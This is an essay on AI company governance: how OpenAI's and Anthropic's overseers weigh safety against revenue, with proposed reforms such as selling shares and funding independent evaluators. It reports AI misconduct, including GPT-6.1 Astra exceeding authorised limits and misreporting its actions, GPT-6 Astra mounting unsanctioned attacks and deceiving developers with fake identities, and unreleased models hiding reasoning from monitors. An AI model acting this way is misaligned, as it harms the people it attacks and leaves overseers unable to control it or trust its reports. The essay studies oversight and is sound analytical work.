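OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to a real conflict between safety and revenue. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch because the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised limits, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. An agent that fails both might delete files nobody asked it to touch and then hide the deletion.

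OpenAI made the announcement the day before its developer conference. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models, and investors had already been reacting badly to news about AI safety. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for accepting these costs in a "seemingly unilateral decision". He also thought it negligent to leave such decisions to a company with strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market.

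The cost was probably smaller than it first looked. OpenAI kept the underlying model as the basis for later versions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Businesses also have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and conceals it, so some of the safety problem was also a defect in the product. OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can't serve all its customers may lose less by postponing a product.

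OpenAI left the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale. On the day OpenAI confirmed it was shelving the new model, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

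An overseer determined to put safety first might also have asked whether GPT-6 Astra should stay on the market. That question was a harder test than whether to postpone its successor, because withdrawing Astra would have cost OpenAI existing revenue. It isn't clear whether the committee considered withdrawing it.

### What the Safety and Security Committee is known to have done

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee and the full board would oversee major launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), managers would brief the committee on safety evaluations. The committee had already examined the criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI launched that month.

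The committee is not publicly known to have delayed any release. In 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed one, citing confidentiality. In July of that year, Altman himself announced that OpenAI was postponing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests.

The committee's role in writing OpenAI's rules is also a little uncertain. In 2024 OpenAI promised a single framework for launches, which the committee would approve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets new AI laws in California and the European Union. The company's legal department manages changes to that document, and the committee receives important ones "for oversight", which is a much weaker role than approving them. This document is separate from the framework promised in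 2024, so the committee may still approve the main safety rules.

The o1 review is also weak evidence about the effect of a financial stake, because it happened a year before the Foundation received its 26% of the company. All of OpenAI's 2026 pauses came after that. Comparing the two periods doesn't show whether owning shares made the overseer more cautious, because by 2026 the models were also much more capable and had begun attacking other organisations.

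### How Anthropic loosened its promise to pause

Anthropic's most revealing decision concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, needs stronger protection against theft and misuse than one that couldn't. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew the safeguards it had ready.

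Anthropic has since weakened the policy more than once. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by some employees who already had access to sensitive systems.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic adopted a third version without the general promise to pause. That version committed the company to delaying in narrower circumstances, chiefly if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

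That is a reasonable argument about the industry, and a promise that nobody expects a company to keep does little good. But the change removed the commitment in the situation where keeping it would have lost the company the most revenue. When several companies have models of similar quality, none has a significant lead, and a company that pauses could lose customers to all the others. An overseer who wanted to stop training in those circumstances could no longer hold managers to their own rule.

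The policy lets Anthropic's board approve changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees' advice is private, so outsiders can't tell whether they supported the February change, opposed it or asked for something stronger.

The Trust wasn't in a strong position at the time. It had three of a possible five trustees, and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had joined only five weeks earlier. The directors it had chosen did not become a majority of the board until April, seven weeks after the change, and there is no sign that they then tried to restore the old promise. The trustees may have agreed with the company's reasoning, which someone without shares can find as persuasive as a founder does.

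If the trustees did support the change, it would show that people with no money at stake can accept a looser safety rule for competitive reasons. A financial stake could still do harm, because directors who owned shares might have loosened the rule sooner or further.

The trustees also see evidence about individual models. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and a manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has adequate safeguards. They must share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. The 2026 version added regular public risk reports. The trustees can object, but they don't vote on the model, and no objection from them has become public.

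### Models Anthropic held back and a seat it left empty

In April 2026 Anthropic also limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic presented the restriction as the company's decision.

In November an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, to improve security for a recent one. The spokesperson added that Anthropic "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Mowshowitz thought the document Anthropic had prepared for investors a month earlier downplayed both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies often stress different things to investors and reporters, so the difference doesn't show that either message was false.

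The Trust's most visible decisions are appointments, and it has sometimes made them slowly. The first director it appointed, Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024, although the original plan had allowed for an election in 2023. In 2026, the Trust took about two months to use its right to a fourth seat, but after Kreps resigned that May, his seat stayed empty for more than four months.

The vacancy, which ended the Trust's majority on the board, overlapped with Anthropic's disclosure in July of three security incidents involving Claude. The Trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board on how to respond, though nobody has suggested that they wanted to.

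### Staff doubts and the companies' replies

On November 24, 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies' strongest internal models could ever be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

Her sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep the strongest future models for internal use.

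Those models have obvious commercial value. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is what overseers exist to prevent.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic's point about internal models matters for oversight because OpenAI's committee has an explicit power to halt releases, but its power over models that only employees use is less certain.

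Neither the Trust nor the Foundation is known to have commented. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman is one of the Foundation's directors, but he published the statement with Brockman and the company, so it can't be treated as the Foundation's independent view.

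Paul Christiano gave the clearest public warning from an overseer so far in his personal statement of September, on joining the Foundation's board. He made it before he had taken part in any known decision about a model.

Managers and researchers have been more outspoken than the bodies above them. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, who has argued for a slowdown despite owning about $20 billion of the company's stock. But a joint slowdown would cost a shareholder less than a pause by one company, because customers would have fewer alternatives to switch to.

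### Why these events cannot settle the comparison

OpenAI, whose overseer has the larger financial stake, has announced more pauses than Anthropic. This does not show that the stake made OpenAI safer, because OpenAI also disclosed dozens of incidents in which its agents acted without permission, each of which gave it another reason to pause. A comparison of pauses should also count the occasions that called for one.

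The companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, while OpenAI was still private. The US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's best models that summer, so managers weren't free to make every decision about access. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's trustees can only choose directors. If the trustees were less active than the committee, their weaker powers might explain the difference better than their lack of shares.

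There is also no larger group of similar companies to study. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The few listed companies of that kind include the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), but none of the listed companies it names has to decide whether to release a frontier AI model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in the same article that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

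Most of what overseers do is also private. If Kolter had told OpenAI's managers in early September that his committee would never approve GPT-6.1 Astra, they might have shelved it and let Jain explain the test results, and the public would have seen the same thing. The committee would then deserve a lot of credit. It would deserve some if the managers shelved the model because they expected a refusal and wanted to avoid an argument, and none if they shelved it for other reasons without consulting the committee.

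A decision by managers can reveal little about the overseers above them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance OpenAI's overseers are strict, meaning that they would put safety first even if it cost the company revenue. Managers have their own reasons to shelve a deceptive model, so suppose they would do it 95% of the time under strict overseers and 85% of the time under lenient ones. Learning that they shelved the model should then raise our estimate that the overseers are strict from 50% to only about 53%.

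It would be far more informative if the committee publicly refused to approve a model that managers wanted to sell. If strict overseers would do this in 30% of such conflicts and lenient ones in 5%, seeing it once would raise the estimated probability that the committee is strict from 50% to about 86%.

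## Ways to separate money from safety authority

Outsiders rarely see an overseer choose between safety and revenue, so they can't easily reward good overseers or replace bad ones. Another approach is to arrange an overseer's finances so that revenue matters less to it. Many people want the public to share in AI companies' profits, which complicates this approach because whoever holds the public's share gains when the company does.

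### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a fund that would own part of the company for the public's benefit. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. Anthropic's board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might donate large sums to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, but it could not use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

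The 5% of its stock that Anthropic committed to a new "public benefit" fund is worth about $75 billion, based on a company value of about $1.5 trillion. Including pledges from its founders and employees, Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the public good, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

The Fund is meant to give the public a share of AI's profits without giving that share to the people who supervise safety. Anthropic's trustees would have no claim on the Fund, and the plan gives the Fund no right to choose directors. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, has both a financial stake and authority over safety.

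But the Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it is separate from the Trust but not from the company. Three days after the announcement, stockholders had not yet approved the plan. Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline, the recipients or who would oversee the Fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic promised more detail in the coming months, along with a public benefit report. It chose this legal form over a charity because it allows different kinds of giving, but the Fund will be less open as a result, since such companies have fewer disclosure duties than charitable foundations.

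The formula for the Fund's growth can also be read in two ways. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion (an invented figure), the board always adds the full 2%, and the Fund spends nothing. The steps could be $500 billion apart, or each could be 50% higher than the last.

| Company's value | Fund's stake if steps are $500 billion apart | Fund's stake if each step is 50% above the last |
| --- | --- | --- |
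| $1 trillion | 5%, or $50 billion | 5%, or $50 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 7%, or $105 billion | 7%, or $105 billion |
| $2 trillion | 9%, or $180 billion | 7%, or $140 billion |
| $3 trillion | 13%, or $390 billion | 9%, or $270 billion |

Either way, the Fund grows much faster than the company. This could give directors a new reason to approve a risky model, especially when the company's value is just below a step. If the company were worth $1.48 trillion, the Fund's 5% would be worth $74 billion. A release that raised the company's value by 2% would let the board increase the Fund's stake to 7%, worth about $106 billion.

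That incentive is probably weaker than it looks. The extra shares would come at other stockholders' expense, so a founder with $20 billion of stock would lose roughly $400 million from each 2% addition. The board can also decline to add any shares. Directors who own billions of dollars of Anthropic shares already have a much stronger financial reason to want a higher price.

Who runs the Fund matters more. Although the Trust is independent and has a public mission, putting its trustees in charge would give them $75 billion in grant money that shrinks whenever they support a costly delay. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem. According to Anthropic's listing document, as quoted by the Associated Press, the Trust's arrangements aim to "minimize" trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance. A separate board would fit that aim better. An automatic formula would also help,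 because the directors who vote on models would no longer decide how fast the Fund grows.

In an April policy paper, OpenAI proposed a more distant arrangement, a Public Wealth Fund that would own a broad range of investments and could pay returns to citizens. Because it would hold many companies, the fund would depend much less on any one model's release. OpenAI did not specify who would pay for it, whereas Anthropic named a block of shares.

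### Investors without votes

Anthropic already separates money from votes for some of its largest investors. Alongside its listing, it sold $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Zinner. The lack of votes limits their influence over who sits on the board, and evidently didn't deter them from investing.

Contracts can give investors influence that their shares do not. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. After the listing, $10 billion of Google's conditional financing was still available. If a long delay made Anthropic miss a target, Google might be able to hold back money without casting a vote. Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, an overseer should check how a pause would affect the company's financing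 before the overseer needs to order one.

### Changing what the OpenAI Foundation owns

The Foundation could reduce its conflict of interest most directly by selling most of its OpenAI shares and buying a broad mix of other investments. It would keep its separate right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

In the earlier example of a release with a 2% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the Foundation, as a 26% owner, would approve the release unless it was willing to give up at least about 10 cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm. If it sold four-fifths of its shares, it would refuse if it was willing to give up about 2 cents. Its new investments would make it even more cautious, because a disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt the Foundation too.

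If the Foundation's stake is worth about $190 billion, it would have to sell about $150 billion of stock. Anthropic's public offering in November was about $81 billion before the banks' extra shares, so selling that much would probably take years. During that time, the directors would have a strong reason to want a high share price, and they might know about a dangerous test result before buyers did. Setting a sales schedule in advance, such as the same number of shares every quarter, would make it harder for them to time sales around such news.

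The main cost of selling is the money the Foundation would give up if OpenAI did very well. If OpenAI's value tripled after the sale, the Foundation would miss out on about $300 billion, minus whatever its other investments earned. Selling would also make it somewhat easier for investors to remove the Foundation's chosen directors. And the Hershey case shows that a charity's plan to diversify can start a political fight, although that plan involved selling control of the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would keep control of OpenAI.

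The Foundation should dispose of its warrant before its shares, because the warrant rewards gambles more than ordinary shares do. Buyers may not want a claim that might pay nothing until 2040, if ever. OpenAI Group could instead exchange the warrant for a smaller number of ordinary shares, which the Foundation could then sell.

The public could keep more of the possible gains if the Foundation gave its OpenAI shares to a new charity with different directors. The new charity would make the grants, and the Foundation would keep its Safety and Security Committee, its control of the company and a fixed endowment. At a 4% annual payout, $2.5 billion in other investments would provide $100 million a year for staff, experts and testing.

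The new charity would have good reason to complain about a costly delay, so it shouldn't have the power to punish the people who ordered the delay. It could promise never to vote its shares to remove a director. Charities can sign away votes, as two owners of Anthropic stock have done, though those two gave their votes to Dario Amodei.

Tax law might complicate the transfer. If the new charity counted as a private foundation, it could normally hold no more than 20% of OpenAI's voting stock, slightly less than the Foundation's estimated 22%. A bigger difficulty is that the two charities might recruit from the same small circle of people, so a director who expected to run the grantmaking charity next year would still care about its wealth.

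No direct evidence shows whether either change would alter safety decisions at an AI company. The audit committee experiment offers some support, since members without stock-like pay were the most objective. But the members' own pay was at stake in that experiment, so the effect on a charity's directors may be smaller.

### Changing who votes on safety at OpenAI

OpenAI could separate the two boards, which share nine directors, without selling any shares. The Danish research supports a small overlap, and observer seats could keep the Foundation informed.

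However, separate boards would leave the Foundation with the same stake. A more independent Foundation board might push harder for growth, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did when it replaced most of its company's directors. Separate boards would work better if the Foundation also sold or gave away most of its shares.

An easier option is to reserve safety votes for people with no link to the endowment. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano don't sit on the company's board, but as Foundation directors they share responsibility for the Foundation's wealth. Under a stricter rule, members of the Safety and Security Committee would have no say over investments or grants. The Foundation's other directors could remove them only for misconduct or incapacity, and would need consent from the attorneys general to weaken the committee. OpenAI accepted a milder version in 2019, when it barred directors with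 financial stakes from voting on certain conflicts.

This rule would cost little to run, but overseers might make expensive mistakes and bear none of the expense. The consumer goods company Unilever had that complaint about Ben & Jerry's, which it bought in 2000 under a deal that left an independent board with authority over the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories. According to Fortune, Unilever's stock fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over the next six months, and seven US states divested almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board's members could act as they liked, "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever", and were hard to remove.

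The announcement probably didn't cause the whole fall, since Unilever also warned investors that week about rising costs. A safety committee would also have narrower powers, and so fewer ways to damage a company. But halting a major model could cost OpenAI far more than Unilever lost.

In 2022 Unilever got around the board by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream. An AI company could try something similar by licensing a model to a partner after its safety committee had blocked the release. The committee's authority would therefore have to cover licences and internal use, as well as public launches.

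### An experiment with auditors' pay

The best evidence for having an outside source pay overseers comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. The state required certain factories to be audited, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test another arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent separate teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

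Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was about 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better auditors. But the researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell how much the source of the pay mattered on its own. The repeat measurements might have been just as important. Also, nobody can measure whether a trustee was right to trust a director in the way that a second team can fairly easily check a chimney reading.

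Even so, the experiment gives Anthropic a reason to pay its trustees from a source it can't cut off. It could make a single irrevocable gift of $100 million to the Trust, which would invest the money outside the AI industry. A 4% annual payout would give the Trust $4 million a year, enough to pay five trustees $300,000 each (an invented fee) and leave $2.5 million for staff. The gift would be less than 0.1% of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its listing and the private sale. But the trustees would control their own budget, so they should publish accounts and have somebody else set their fees.

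### Longer terms, waiting periods and independent staff

If Anthropic's trustees served a single five-year term instead of renewable one-year terms, they would not need to stay popular with their colleagues to keep their seats. Staggering the terms would open one of the five seats each year. The Federal Reserve's board has a stronger version of this system, since a member who completes a full 14-year term cannot serve another.

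There is some evidence that people change their decisions when they want another term. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Huber and Gordon found that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. Trustees don't face voters, but they too know who can end their tenure.

Longer terms would make a poor trustee harder to replace, so the Trust would need a procedure for removing someone incompetent or dishonest. Longer terms also would not stop trustees from leaving early.

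A waiting period would address the most worrying kind of departure. Federal law generally bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave the government. Under a similar rule, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar could not have become an Anthropic executive until August 2027. The research on credit analysts found that they were too generous to companies that later hired them. That supports the concern behind such a rule but doesn't show that a one-year wait would solve the problem.

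Anthropic could adopt the rule itself by promising not to hire trustees for a year after they leave. That would probably be simpler than restricting the trustees, because California courts rarely enforce agreements that stop people from taking a job. But it would shrink the pool of candidates, since some experts would not want to rule out working at a leading AI company. The Trust could make the wait easier by paying departing trustees for part of it.

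The trustees also need their own staff. With $2.5 million a year, they might hire six or seven specialists to read full test results, question engineers and prepare advice without going through Anthropic's managers. These specialists would be expensive and hard to find, and Anthropic would have to trust them with its secrets.

In October, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its listing documents, which largely met a long-standing request. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that pressure to be transparent might be as powerful as the company's other safeguards.

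The trustees could go further by publishing their advice after a delay of, say, six months. The public would then know whether they had supported Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause. Publication might make the trustees more guarded, and managers might tell them less. The Trust could limit this by publishing only its position and main reasons.

### Evaluators inside the companies

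Outside experts can give overseers evidence that doesn't come from the company's staff. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

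OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A report on a dangerous model published two months after launch would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to release the model. Evaluators should therefore be able to send their full findings straight to the Trust or the Foundation's committee before a release.

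Unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter a bank, METR's staff work at Anthropic by agreement. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep its embedded evaluators even without an industry-wide deal. But a company that can decline to renew an evaluator's access has some influence over the evaluator, even if it can't edit the reports. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to halt a model.

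METR has relied on donations and has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Not being paid by the companies protects it from the pressure on Gujarat's auditors to please paying clients. Its donors could still own AI shares, so it would help to know who they are. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a business, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was among its investors in 2025. Such a link might make an assessor too harsh instead of too lenient.

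Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before knowing the standards.

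If the companies also pay those auditors, they will recreate the system that worked so badly in Gujarat. They could instead pay into a central pool, and a public body could assign auditors at random and send second teams to repeat some of the tests. Few organisations can assess the most advanced models, so a company might sometimes get an unsuitable auditor. Auditors who moved between companies would also learn competitors' secrets. Money should be less of an obstacle. If each company paid $25 million a year, the pool would have $150 million, and Anthropic's contribution would equal a little over three hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.
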